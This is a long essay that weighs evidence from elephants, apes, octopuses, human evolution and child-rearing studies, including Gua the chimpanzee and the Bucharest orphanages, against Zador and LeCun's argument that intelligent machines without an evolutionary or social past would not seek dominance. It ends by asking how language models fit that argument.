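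Male Asian elephants fit the remark about testosterone fairly well. They compete for females during musth, a recurring reproductive state that begins with a surge of androgens (the group of hormones that includes testosterone), according to *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)*. Bonobos, however, cast doubt on the link to testosterone as a general rule.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

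Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives, and both live in groups. Chimpanzee males usually dominate females and sometimes kill other chimpanzees. Among bonobos, females commonly outrank males, and nobody has confirmed a killing. Female bonobos hold that rank partly by joining forces against males. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (2025) reports that males were the victims in 85% of the attacks that females made together, some of which caused severe injuries. A theory that ties dominance to testosterone would not predict this pattern.

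Male bonobos are quarrelsome, despite their species' reputation for being peaceful. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) compares records from observers who followed one male at a time, covering 12 bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. Aggressive acts involving the followed male were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos as among the chimpanzees, and acts with physical contact were 3.0 times as frequent.

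Males joined forces in 13.2% of attacks by the chimpanzees under observation, but in only 1.0% of those by the bonobos. Mouginot and colleagues think this may explain why chimpanzees fight less often. A chimpanzee who starts a fight may face several opponents, and he may also need his rival's help to defend their territory. A bonobo risks less by starting a fight and has something to gain from it. In both species, males who made more physical attacks mated more often with females who showed signs of fertility.

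Other comparisons give different results. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 189 apes in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference in aggression between the species. Chimpanzee males directed more of their aggression at females, and bonobo females directed more of theirs at males. Groups of the same species differed widely, with bonobos making up two of the three most aggressive groups and two of the three least aggressive. Bryon and colleagues also cite a comparison of wild males that found more physical aggression among chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda than among bonobos at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the reverse of the Kokolopori and Gombe result. Because groups vary so much, a study of two or three groups per species is weak evidence about the species.

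The difference in killing has held up better. As the anthropologist Brian Hare told The New York Times (2024), "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't." Some of that killing seems to gain chimpanzees land. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* that after males of the Ngogo community killed neighbours and expanded their territory, the community's females had more young and more of the infants survived. These raids depend on group life, since a lone male could hardly carry one out. But the raiders' community gained territory from the killings, not subordinates. Aggression, rank and killing can vary separately, even between two species this closely related.

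### Octopuses

Apes and elephants all have some social life, though orangutans have little. Octopuses provide a stronger test. They can solve problems, use tools and navigate, and a few have been seen playing. Yet *Grow Smart and Die Young*, by Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, points out that cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) live fast, short lives in simple social environments. The usual explanations of vertebrate intelligence, which rely on long lives and complex societies, do not fit them. Amodio and colleagues propose that cephalopods' ancestors faced much heavier predation after losing their external shells.

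*Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) supports the idea that large brains can evolve without social living. LSE's *Ecological factors not social behaviour explain brain size in cephalopods* reports that cephalopod species living in shallow water near the seafloor tended to have larger brains than those living deeper. The researchers suggest that richer habitats provide more calories and require more learning and flexibility.

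An octopus has little need for rank, but it defends itself with camouflage and mimicry, and it can be dangerous to its own kind. All the main groups of cephalopods without external shells have cannibalistic tendencies, especially when food is short or one animal is much bigger than another, according to *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans*. *Social tolerance in Octopus laqueus* notes that researchers have seen octopus cannibalism both in the wild and in the laboratory, though some species tolerate company surprisingly well. At two crowded sites in the wild, octopuses also gathered debris in their arms and threw it with a jet of water. Most throws missed other octopuses, but *In the line of fire* reports that hits were fairly common and gives evidence that some were aimed.

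Octopuses can also form hierarchies. *Octopus vulgaris* and six other species have done so in laboratory groups, according to *I Know My Neighbour*, which notes that captivity may have produced the hierarchies. Some lizards, canaries and cats also switch from solitary or territorial living to hierarchies when people confine them together. This is a difficulty for LeCun's argument, because an animal that shows no interest in rank in the wild may never have been in a situation where rank mattered.

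### When rank pays

De Silva and colleagues suggest why crowding might have this effect. When two animals meet only once, the loser of a fight can leave and the result hardly matters afterwards. But if they meet every day at the same waterhole, fighting each time harms both, and the weaker one loses less by giving way. Hierarchies should therefore be strongest where the same individuals keep meeting over something that one of them can control, and weak where animals can easily avoid one another, as they can at Uda Walawe and over much of Borneo.

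Feeding orangutans may make it easier for one male to father a large share of the offspring. At the two wild Bornean sites that Scott and colleagues regard as least disturbed, the most successful male fathered about a third of the offspring in a typical five-year period. At Camp Leakey, which had a feeding station, the figure was about 57%. Scott and colleagues suspect that the food drew females to one place, where a single male could keep other males away. The samples are small, and Camp Leakey also had formerly captive orangutans and veterinary care, so the feeding station may not be the whole explanation.

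LeCun is therefore right that intelligence doesn't determine how hierarchical a species is, and repeated contact with the same individuals does seem to matter. But he and Zador need the animal evidence to support a broader conclusion, that an intelligent creature without a social past would not attack others. The octopus is poor evidence for this, because it can eat a smaller neighbour for food without gaining any status. Both solitary and social animals defend themselves and compete for food or mates, and this can be deadly without any wish to dominate.

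An animal can also win rank without wanting it. Field biologists measure dominance by recording which animal gives way to which. When an old elephant pushes a younger one off a patch of mud, she may want to be in charge, or she may just want the mud. Either motive can produce dominance in this sense, so the counts from Tuanan or Samburu cannot show whether the animals treat rank as a final goal or only compete for what it brings.

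### The trouble with arguing from animals to AI

Even as evidence about animals, these species provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated about two million years ago, and Asian and African elephants about six million years ago. If male chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all compete for females because the males of their common ancestor did, they count as one observation, not three. Differences between close relatives are also hard to interpret. Michael Wilson, one of Mouginot's co-authors, says in University of Minnesota's *Belligerent bonobos* that the ancestor humans shared with chimpanzees and bonobos was "probably really different" from all three. Octopuses are the most valuable addition because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago, long before either line evolved intelligent animals.

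A small sample can refute the idea that intelligence always brings a craving for power, because one clever species with little interest in rank is enough, and female Asian elephants come close to being such a species. Showing that social life or testosterone produces the craving would require measuring intelligence, sociability, hormones and dominance in many species, chosen before the results were known, and allowing for shared ancestry. Zador and LeCun made no such comparison, and they gave no data for their remark that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

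The main problem is that natural selection shaped every animal in the sample, and a larger sample would not solve it. A gardener who has watered all her pots can compare them to learn whether clay is better than sand, but not whether the seeds would sprout without water. Similarly, comparing animals can show that rank-seeking depends on ecology, but it cannot show what a mind that natural selection had not shaped would want.

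Neither side can settle the dispute by pointing to animals. Zador and LeCun cannot use them to show that a mind not shaped by natural selection would have no urge to survive, because no such animal exists. Their opponents cannot conclude that a clever machine will protect itself just because every clever animal does. An octopus that hides from a predator inherited the habit from ancestors that survived by hiding, but it also has to stay alive to catch the crab it was hunting. The first explanation would not apply to a machine that nothing had selected for survival, but the second might. Watching animals cannot reveal whether the second would be enough on its own, because every animal that pursues goals also has ancestors that survived.

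## How human ancestors became cooperative and norm-following

Other apes compete in many of the same ways people do. People are more unusual in how they cooperate with non-relatives and follow norms. They share food with non-relatives, help strangers, and feel guilty about breaking a rule even when nobody saw. These motives are the ones most likely to need a specifically human history. Researchers look for that history among the hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line.

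Natural selection makes cooperation puzzling, because an animal that makes sacrifices to help a non-relative should have fewer offspring than one that accepts help and gives none. Michael Tomasello thinks helping benefited the helper because hominins came to depend on partners for food. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks selfishness became dangerous because groups punished it. The anthropologists Brian Hare and Richard Wrangham argue that selection against hot-tempered individuals tamed the species, much as breeders tamed the wolf.

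### Partners who needed one another

*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) starts from what game theorists call the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, or they can catch a stag together and eat much better. A hunter who gives up his hare goes hungry if the other doesn't join him. As long as catching the stag requires both hunters, neither gains by letting the other do the work, so cooperation can begin without altruism.

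Tomasello and his co-authors think hominins began foraging together as scavengers. About two million years ago the climate became cooler and drier, open country spread, and ground-living monkeys competed with early humans for plant food. Large carcasses were an alternative, but keeping other carnivores away would have taken several individuals. Hominins later began actively hunting in groups, perhaps 800,000 years ago, and there is evidence that people carried large prey back to a home base between 400,000 and 200,000 years ago.

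A strong dominance drive gets in the way of cooperation, as an experiment with chimpanzees shows. Two chimpanzees had to pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring in a platform of food. Pairs often succeeded when the food was in two piles. When it was in one pile, the dominant animal often took everything, the other lost interest, and cooperation broke down over the following trials. Three-year-old children worked together readily in both conditions. Children of that age also shared a reward more equally if they had earned it together than if they had worked separately side by side or done nothing for it. Chimpanzees rarely shared, and working together did not make them share more.

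Among scavengers, an individual who hogged the carcass would have struggled to find partners, so tolerant individuals would have eaten better and left more young. Dependence on partners could also favour helping them outside the hunt. Tomasello and colleagues write the condition for this as sB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the number of offspring the helper gives up by helping. The stake, s, measures how much the helper needs this particular individual alive and well for future hunts. If saving a partner will eventually bring the helper 1.3 extra offspring, the helper gains overall even if saving her means giving up 1.2.

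Hominins that cared about their partners left more offspring, who inherited that concern. They helped without calculating how it would affect their descendants, just as a thirsty antelope drinks without calculating how water will affect its own. If this is right, concern for others became a final goal because it had been useful, and it can now lead someone to help a stranger who will never be useful to them.

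Tomasello's second step came with modern humans, when groups grew larger and competed with one another. People now had to work with members of their own group whom they hardly knew. Talking, cooking and netting fish in the local way showed who belonged and let strangers coordinate. The judgments that partners had once made about one another became norms that everybody knew and that applied to everybody. When a party gathers honey, for example, the person who smokes out the bees has to do it in a certain way or nobody gets any, so anyone who does it differently has done it wrong. Three-year-olds already object when somebody breaks such a rule. Chimpanzees retaliate against individuals who harm them, but in experiments they have not punished those who harm others.

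People also apply norms to themselves. Someone who steals honey may enjoy having it but still feel guilty. The guilt makes another theft less likely and, if others notice it, shows them that the thief accepts the rule. But people help insiders more than outsiders and care more about what insiders think of them, so a person can follow every norm of their own group and still go to war with a neighbouring group.

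Most of the evidence for this history comes from living apes and people. Tomasello and his colleagues use chimpanzees as a rough guide to the common ancestor they share with humans. They also treat the order in which children develop, collaborating first and grasping norms later, as a hint about the order in which these abilities evolved. Both are reasonable guides, but they can't show when the changes happened. The role of war is also uncertain. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, points out that societies with more warfare also tend to have more violence between individuals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition between groups made people gentler within them.

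Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes offer a rival to Tomasello's account, based on childcare rather than hunting. They propose that human cooperative skills began with infants trying to win care and attention from several adults (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017, *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*). Tomasello's group accepts that shared childcare shaped human emotions, but doubts that it explains how people came to plan joint tasks and divide up the work.

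### What children can do and what they want to do

The largest comparison of young children with other apes comes from Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees at African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. In the social tasks, participants had to copy a solution, follow a pointing finger or work out what an adult was trying to do.

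| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' gaze and intentions | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical problems and did far better on social ones. Much of the social gap comes from social learning, which had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children would average about 68% and the chimpanzees about 49%. The physical scores also hide large differences. Chimpanzees did much better with the stick (74% against 23%), while children were better at inferring where a reward was from a noise or a change of shape. Herrmann and colleagues concede that humans may specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds.

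These tasks mostly measure skill. A child who can tell what an adult is trying to do could use that knowledge to help, obstruct or deceive the adult. The copying score may be a partial exception, since children like to copy others even when they know a better method. But a species could in principle score 74% on the social tasks without having sympathy for anyone.

An experiment on helping reveals more about motives. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, had an adult stranger run into small problems in front of 24 infants aged 18 months. In one of the ten situations, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it. In another, he bumped into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each situation had a control version without a problem. For example, he threw the marker down on purpose. The controls let the researchers check that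 infants were not just picking things up for fun.

In six of the ten situations, the infants performed the helpful action significantly more often than in the control version, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to act. In 84% of cases they acted before the man had looked at them or mentioned his problem, and they got neither reward nor praise. *The roots of human altruism* (2009) adds that rewarding infants for helping weakens the tendency. That is hard to explain if they help to get something, and it suggests that helping is close to a final goal for them. But their motive may not be pure concern for the other person, since young children also seem to enjoy joining in with what others are doing.

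Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young, human-raised chimpanzees. All three fetched objects that their caretaker was reaching for. One, Annet, did so nine times when the caretaker needed the object and never when she didn't. None helped reliably with the other kinds of problems. The chimpanzees knew the caretaker well, and people had previously rewarded them for handing over things they were holding, so this is weak evidence about chimpanzees in general.

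A larger study the following year, Warneken, Hare and colleagues' *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (2007), found that semi-free-ranging chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, whether or not they got a reward. The chimpanzees also used a newly learned skill to let an unrelated chimpanzee reach food. In other experiments, however, chimpanzees pulling in food for themselves did not care whether a companion got some too, whereas two-year-old children preferred the option that fed both. Tomasello and his co-authors reconcile these findings by suggesting that chimpanzees will help another get food only when they have no chance of getting it themselves.

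Some willingness to help is therefore probably older than the hominins. An account of later human evolution has to explain why people help in many more situations, share food they could have kept, and feel bound by rules. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, makes a similar distinction. He accepts that other animals show compassion and concern, but thinks that only humans have duty, guilt, shame and a sense of fairness.

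### Groups that kept bullies down

In many small societies of foragers and simple farmers, adult men live roughly as political equals, and leaders have little power to give orders. Most anthropologists had explained this by circumstances, such as a nomadic life in which nobody can accumulate much property. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993), Boehm argued instead that these societies have an upside-down hierarchy, in which the followers jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

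When milder measures fail, the followers may kill the offender. Boehm collected reports that the !Kung of southern Africa executed extremely aggressive men, and that Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land got rid of men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, handed a quarrelsome man known for strong magic to a vengeance party from a neighbouring group. Among the Yaruro of South America, a chief was killed for making private deals with outsiders.

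Once a coalition can kill the strongest man in the group, it can kill anybody. A reputation for meanness or for bringing bad luck then becomes dangerous, and people who share and conform live longer. Wrangham compares this cooperation to a tax that people impose on themselves to avoid something worse. At first they might follow the rules only out of fear, which requires them to judge correctly, every time, whether anyone will find out if they break one. Someone with a conscience makes fewer fatal mistakes, so over many generations selection could turn rule-following from an instrumental goal into something people want for its own sake.

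On this account, people never lost the desire for power. A Southern Illinois University Edwardsville summary of Boehm's ideas gives the maxim as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." Boehm used this to explain why hierarchy could return with chiefdoms and states. It also means that living in groups gave people both a wish to be in charge and a strong dislike of anyone else being in charge, so a social past does not simply make a species more domineering.

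Wrangham supports the idea but lists serious gaps in it. Nobody has formally worked out when subordinates benefit from killing an alpha male, who may also be useful to the group, and nobody knows how often early humans executed one another. Chimpanzees also sometimes gang up and kill members of their own group, yet they have not developed consciences.

Wrangham thinks language explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees, he argues, cannot agree in advance on whom to kill and when. People who can talk can test each other's loyalties, settle on a plan and surprise a much stronger man at little risk to themselves. He prefers this explanation to the theory that weapons made the difference, because people already had good spears 400,000 years ago, well before the anatomical changes that he thinks the killings caused.

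Living foragers are an imperfect guide to how early humans lived because they differ so much from one another. Cheng (2019), in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, notes that informal differences in rank appear even among the most egalitarian foragers. Their influential men cannot coerce anyone and have to attract followers by being skilled and useful. Some small societies recognise a leader outright. Foragers also vary in how many men have several wives and how long young men must wait to marry, both of which affect how hard men compete. McCall (2025), in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition*, found that population density was by far the strongest influence on these mating systems. The !Kung may therefore be a poor model for early humans who lived at other densities or in other kinds of places.

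### Self-domestication

Wrangham and Hare connect this social history to changes in human bodies. Domesticated mammals commonly share a set of features that biologists call the domestication syndrome, including shorter faces, smaller teeth and less difference between the sexes. The Russian geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes and mink solely for docility, and the animals developed other features of the syndrome too. Modern humans show several of these features compared with earlier hominins. The oldest known fossils of our lineage, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 315,000 years old and already show short faces and small teeth.

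The self-domestication hypothesis attributes human cooperation and norm-following to a long period of selection against aggression, without a breeder. Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, quote Hare's view that selection for friendliness over aggression within the group dominated late human evolution. Wrangham thinks much of this selection happened through executions, over some 12,000 generations. As evidence that people are tamer, he estimates that fights within human groups are between a hundred and a thousand times less frequent than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos.

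That estimate seems to conflict with the human record of massacre and war. To address this, Wrangham distinguishes two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an impulsive response to a threat, insult or frustration, such as hitting someone who shoves you in a bar. Planned, or proactive, aggression is a deliberate attack made to gain something, such as poisoning an uncle for the inheritance. According to *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, humans have a low propensity for reactive aggression compared with chimpanzees, but a high propensity for planned aggression compared with many primates.

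Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that reactive and planned aggression involve the same parts of the brain but different wiring between them, so selection can change one without the other. Breeders can produce rats with high planned and low reactive aggression, the combination he sees in people. However, a burglar who plans a theft may panic and shoot, and *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* notes that researchers dispute any strict division into two types because one person can show both.

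There is also less evidence about planned aggression in the past than in the present. Wrangham acknowledged to The Ecologist that it leaves no obvious mark on the skull, so fossils show very little of it. There are rare exceptions, such as the remains of hunter-gatherers massacred at Nataruk in Kenya about 10,000 years ago. His claim that planned aggression stayed high therefore depends largely on comparisons between living species. Those comparisons, such as the one between chimpanzees and bonobos, are better supported for killing than for everyday fights.

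The distinction between reactive and planned aggression matters for the argument about AI because planned violence is a means to an end. The men who execute a bully may be calm, and may even like him. They need a goal he obstructs, the ability to plan, and no inner restraint strong enough to stop them. When Zador and LeCun linked dominance to testosterone and to males fighting over mates, they described something closer to reactive aggression. If Wrangham is right, human evolution reduced that kind of aggression, but people remained extremely dangerous.

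Humans can kill without being hot-tempered, but this does not mean that any intelligent planner will turn to violence. Human killings still depend on goals, such as safety, revenge or land, and those goals have an evolutionary history. If selection can raise or lower planned aggression separately from hot-tempered aggression, as the evidence from rats suggests, then a readiness to attack in cold blood may also be partly an evolved tendency, rather than just a by-product of being able to plan.

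### How well the taming hypothesis stands up

The proposed biological link between tameness and short faces is the neural crest, a group of cells in the early embryo. These cells migrate and form parts of many tissues, including the skull bones and the adrenal glands, which produce stress hormones. Breeders who choose the calmest animals would be choosing animals with weaker adrenal glands. If those glands are weaker because the neural crest is less active, the face and coat would also change.

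Biologists have criticized this idea on several grounds. Domesticated species differ widely in which features they show, and some critics think the syndrome is too vaguely defined to count as real. McCall reports that many of its common features apparently have nothing to do with the neural crest, and that little direct genetic evidence links tameness to the bodily changes through neural crest cells. Others accept the syndrome but attribute it to captivity, which changes how males compete and how females choose mates. On that view, short faces in domesticated animals are not a direct sign of selection for tameness, so short faces in human fossils are weaker evidence of it.

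Recent work has not settled the matter. *Neural crest cell biology shapes lizard skull evolution across evolutionary time scales* (2025) gives the mechanism some support. In common wall lizards, most of the variation in head shape associated with a particular set of colours and behaviours occurs in the skull bones that come from the neural crest. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* (2025) defends human self-domestication but concedes that not all domesticated animals have the full set of features and that experts disagree about the neural crest. *The cost of language* (2025) claims widespread consensus that self-domestication explains the change in human skulls, but the disputes McCall describes make that claim hard to accept.

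Timing is another problem, especially for Wrangham's version. Estimates of when spoken language began range from early in the history of our genus to as late as 50,000 years ago. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, made similar tools and wore beads, so many researchers think they could talk, yet their faces remained heavily built. Human faces also kept becoming lighter in build long after our species appeared, even after the last ice age ended. McCall argues that a single early event such as the origin of language cannot explain such a long trend. He points instead to changes in population density and in how strongly men competed for mates.

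*Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham himself as saying that it is impossible to calculate how often people executed one another in the distant past. Shilton, Breski and colleagues (2020), in *Human Social Evolution*, propose self-control as an alternative to domestication. This would change the account of human motives, because a man who holds in his rage still feels it, whereas a domesticated man would seldom feel it. Wrangham objects that better self-control does not explain what stopped the violent men who had no wish to control themselves.

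In 2026, researchers who accept self-domestication were still proposing several causes for it. *Swearing as a catalyst of technological development*, published that March, lists a worsening climate, the settlement of new territories, shared parenting and changes in how people found food. The hypothesis is best regarded as a serious possibility. The evidence that people have unusually strong cooperative motives does not depend on it, because that evidence comes from observing living people, including infants who can barely talk.

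Even the hypothesis's main supporters believe that a species can become less aggressive in more than one way. They suggest that female bonobos formed coalitions against aggressive males, who then had fewer offspring, so bonobos became less aggressive without language or executions. In humans, the need for hunting partners, help with childcare and fear of the group could each have strengthened cooperative motives, and may well have done so together. Natural selection could act on animals living in groups in all of these ways, so they support premise 1, that selection and social life produced human motives, but they do not test premise 2, that nothing else can produce them.

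## What growing up in a society adds to inherited motives

According to Premise 1, human motives come from natural selection and life in society. "Life in society" can mean the group life of many generations of ancestors, or a person's own upbringing among parents, playmates and rules. LeCun's remarks about social species concern the ancestors. A child or a monkey that grows up alone still inherits whatever group life bred into its species.

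To find out how much evolutionary and social history each contribute to human motives, researchers need cases in which one is present and the other is missing or altered. Examples include a chimpanzee raised in a human family and a human baby raised in a badly staffed orphanage.

### Gua and Donald

In 1799 a hunting party in a French forest found a boy of about 11 or 12 who could not talk. A doctor spent a long time teaching him, with limited success. Life in the wild might have left the boy unable to learn, or his parents might have abandoned him because he already had a disability. The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella wanted to find out whether isolation could cause such problems. They could not isolate a healthy baby from people, so they did the reverse and raised a baby chimpanzee as a child.

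In 1931, Kellogg and Kellogg began raising Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, with their ten-month-old son Donald (*The Ape and the Child*, 1933). For nine months they dressed, fed and cuddled the two alike, and never treated Gua as a pet. She learned to eat with a spoon, drink from a glass and open doors, all better than the average child of her age. The phrases she responded to contained 95 different words, compared with 107 for Donald. She never learned to speak, and according to Time's *Babe & Ape* (1933), the closest she came was pouting her lips in an effort to say "Papa".

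Gua's motives are harder to explain than her skills. She attached herself to Winthrop so strongly that for the first month she would hardly let go of his trousers, and when he went out she dragged his old overalls around the house. Being left alone seemed to be the worst punishment for her, whereas Donald often played happily by himself. Gua attacked Luella if Winthrop made a threatening movement towards Luella, but also if Luella slapped him. After a scolding, Gua screamed until somebody accepted a kiss from her, and then sighed loudly enough to be heard a metre away.

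The Kelloggs judged the human household's contribution by asking whether a chimpanzee could have developed each behaviour without human surroundings. They credited the household with Gua's using a spoon, opening doors, obeying and kissing to apologise. They thought her biting and most of her distinctive emotional reactions would have appeared anyway. They could not classify her dependence on company, her attachment to one person or her affection for Donald. The clearest effects of a human upbringing were therefore on Gua's abilities, and its effects on her motives were mostly uncertain.

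Even Gua's kiss of apology may not have involved a new motive. She already kissed things to explore them when she arrived. The household probably taught her that a kiss could win back favour, but she may have wanted her protector's favour from the start. The Kelloggs thought she had transferred her dependence from her mother to Winthrop.

Gua and Donald both broke rules when they thought no one was watching. At 11 months, Gua carried a toy block behind a piece of furniture and bent down to check whether anyone could see her before she chewed it, which she knew she was not allowed to do. It seemed to the Kelloggs that she obeyed to please her superiors, without any idea that an act was wrong. Donald, told to leave a fountain pen alone, reached for it again as soon as the adult's back was turned. The experiment ended when he was about 19 months old, well before the age of three, when children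 object to other people's rule-breaking. It therefore cannot show whether Gua would ever have come to care about norms.

Donald imitated Gua more than she imitated anyone. From the age of 14 months, he copied the grunt she gave at the sight of food and used it when he wanted an orange. He also began biting the walls, as she did.

The study provides limited evidence because it compared only one chimpanzee with one boy, and Gua had already spent seven months with her mother. The Kelloggs wrote that anyone repeating it should start with an ape no more than a month old, give it older children as companions and preferably continue for longer. They also recognised that chimpanzees mature faster than children, so any comparison by age favours Gua.

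### Later apes in human care

Researchers call apes "enculturated" if humans raised them or trained them intensively. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh studied two of the best known, the bonobos Kanzi and Panbanisha, as they communicated with lexigrams, which are symbols that stand for words. Much of the research on enculturated apes concerns imitation.

*Evaluating the influence of action- and subject-specific factors on chimpanzee action copying* describes a test in which Tomasello and his colleagues showed actions with new objects to three enculturated apes and three apes raised by their own mothers. The mother-raised apes were much poorer imitators. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, adds that children aged 30 months were almost twice as accurate as the enculturated apes at copying simple, familiar actions. The apes did better than the children at brushing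 foam onto the floor and wiping it with a squeegee, possibly because the apes had done such things before. The size of the difference between the groups is very uncertain because each group of apes had only three members and the apes' ages ranged from 3 to 21.

Subiaul concludes that human contact makes apes better at copying actions they already know, but that they remain poor at copying new actions and gestures that involve no object. He thinks the remaining gap between apes and humans reflects mechanisms that evolved in humans for learning language and complex tool use. Tomasello has suggested that apes may instead lack the right cultural input. Other researchers hold that enculturated apes learn more ways of coping with people without any deeper change in how they think.

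All of this concerns skill, but there is also slight evidence of a change in motivation. According to *Learning from communication versus observation in great apes*, young chimpanzees and orangutans in human care tended to imitate a person even when they got nothing for it, so they may have been copying for its own sake, as children do. If so, human care had strengthened a social motive or created one. But training could also explain such behaviour. Two other young chimpanzees had imitation lessons five days a week for several months before their test, and a habit learned that way might continue for a while without reward.

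Care also affects how well chimpanzees develop by the standards of their own species. *Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports that laboratory chimpanzees' social understanding varied with how much emotional engagement they had experienced. Human infants became much better at joint attention (sharing attention to an object with someone else) from ten months, but the chimpanzees did not. The researchers could not tell whether this was because they were chimpanzees or because they lived in an institution.

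### Children in Bucharest institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided the problem that makes the French boy's case hard to interpret. In 2001 its researchers began recruiting 136 abandoned children, aged 6 to 31 months, from six Romanian institutions where staff had too many children to give each one much attention. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign 68 children to foster families and 68 to the care they would otherwise have received. Random assignment should have spread any disabilities the children already had fairly evenly between the groups.

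The project followed the children until they were 16 to 18. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 measurements from 130 of them. The foster care group had fewer signs of reactive attachment disorder, in which a child seldom seeks comfort from a caregiver or responds to it. This difference of 0.61 standard deviations was the largest effect in the analysis. The group also had fewer signs of disinhibited social engagement disorder, in which a child is as familiar with strangers as with people they know. That difference was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with an effect of 0.39 on IQ. Foster care had no clear effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

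These figures probably understate the effect of family life, because both groups started life in institutions and all but 13 of the children in the other group had also moved into families by age 18. But the attachment scores came from caregivers, and foster parents may have described their children more kindly than institution staff did.

A child who never looks for comfort may not want it, or may have learned that nobody comes. The foster children's quick recovery favours the second explanation. Their withdrawal scores became indistinguishable from those of children who had never lived in an institution, so whatever inherited tendency leads children to form attachments had apparently survived the neglect. The children who were friendly to everyone were also interested in people, but had failed to direct that interest at particular people.

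*How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) reports that infants normally form attachments at seven to nine months, and that only extreme neglect prevents it. The inherited tendency needs some experience to develop, but almost any family provides enough. Timing also matters, since children who entered foster care by 24 months had more secure attachments at 42 months than those who entered later. In a separate study of 165 Romanian children adopted by British families, nearly all those with lasting problems typical of severe deprivation had been adopted after six months of age. Some of those problems continued into adulthood.

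Neglect did not make the children less aggressive. Foster care had almost no effect on behaviour problems such as aggression and rule-breaking in early childhood, but by adolescence the foster group had fewer of them. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a similar benefit at age 16.

Experiments on monkeys had already suggested that hostility does not depend on a social upbringing. Starting in the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues separated infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers. Some spent their first six to twelve months unable to see, hear or touch another monkey. These monkeys grew up withdrawn, rocked and huddled by themselves, and showed abnormal levels of aggression. Nelson and colleagues note that later contact with younger monkeys reversed much of the damage. According to teaching material from Columbia University, isolation after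 the age of 18 months did not have these effects.

Growing up without company disrupts attachment and play in primates, but it doesn't remove their capacity for aggression and can make them more aggressive. A mind without a social life therefore wouldn't necessarily be peaceful. However, monkeys and children inherit the capacity for aggression, so these results give no reason to expect it from a machine that inherits nothing.

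### Where AI systems fit

The table sorts these cases by whether the individual had human ancestors and whether it had a normal human upbringing.

| | Normal human upbringing | No normal human upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ancestry** | Most people: attachment, sympathy, rivalry and, by about age three, concern for norms | Children who stayed in the Bucharest institutions: inherited social motives, but more often withdrawn from caregivers or friendly to everyone |
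| **No human ancestry** | Gua and later human-raised apes: ape motives with some human skills, and perhaps a liking for copying people | Apes raised by other apes: ape motives. On a literal reading, also AI systems |

AI systems have neither human ancestors nor a childhood, so on a literal reading they belong at the bottom right. But they have little in common with the apes there, which were raised by their mothers and have a long evolutionary history. If the rows instead separated individuals with any evolved ancestors from those with none, every child, ape and monkey in this research would be in one row, and AI systems would be alone in the other.

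Language models are also hard to classify, because developers train them on a vast written record of people who had both an evolutionary and a social history. That record describes what people want and how they treat one another, and much of it consists of people arguing, apologising and asking for things. A model might learn from it some of what a child inherits from ancestors and learns from parents.

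Donald's grunt shows why this is hard to judge. He learned from Gua how to ask for an orange, but he would have wanted one without her. A language model might similarly learn how jealous people talk without becoming jealous. We need experiments on the models themselves to find out whether they acquire anything more than a way of talking.

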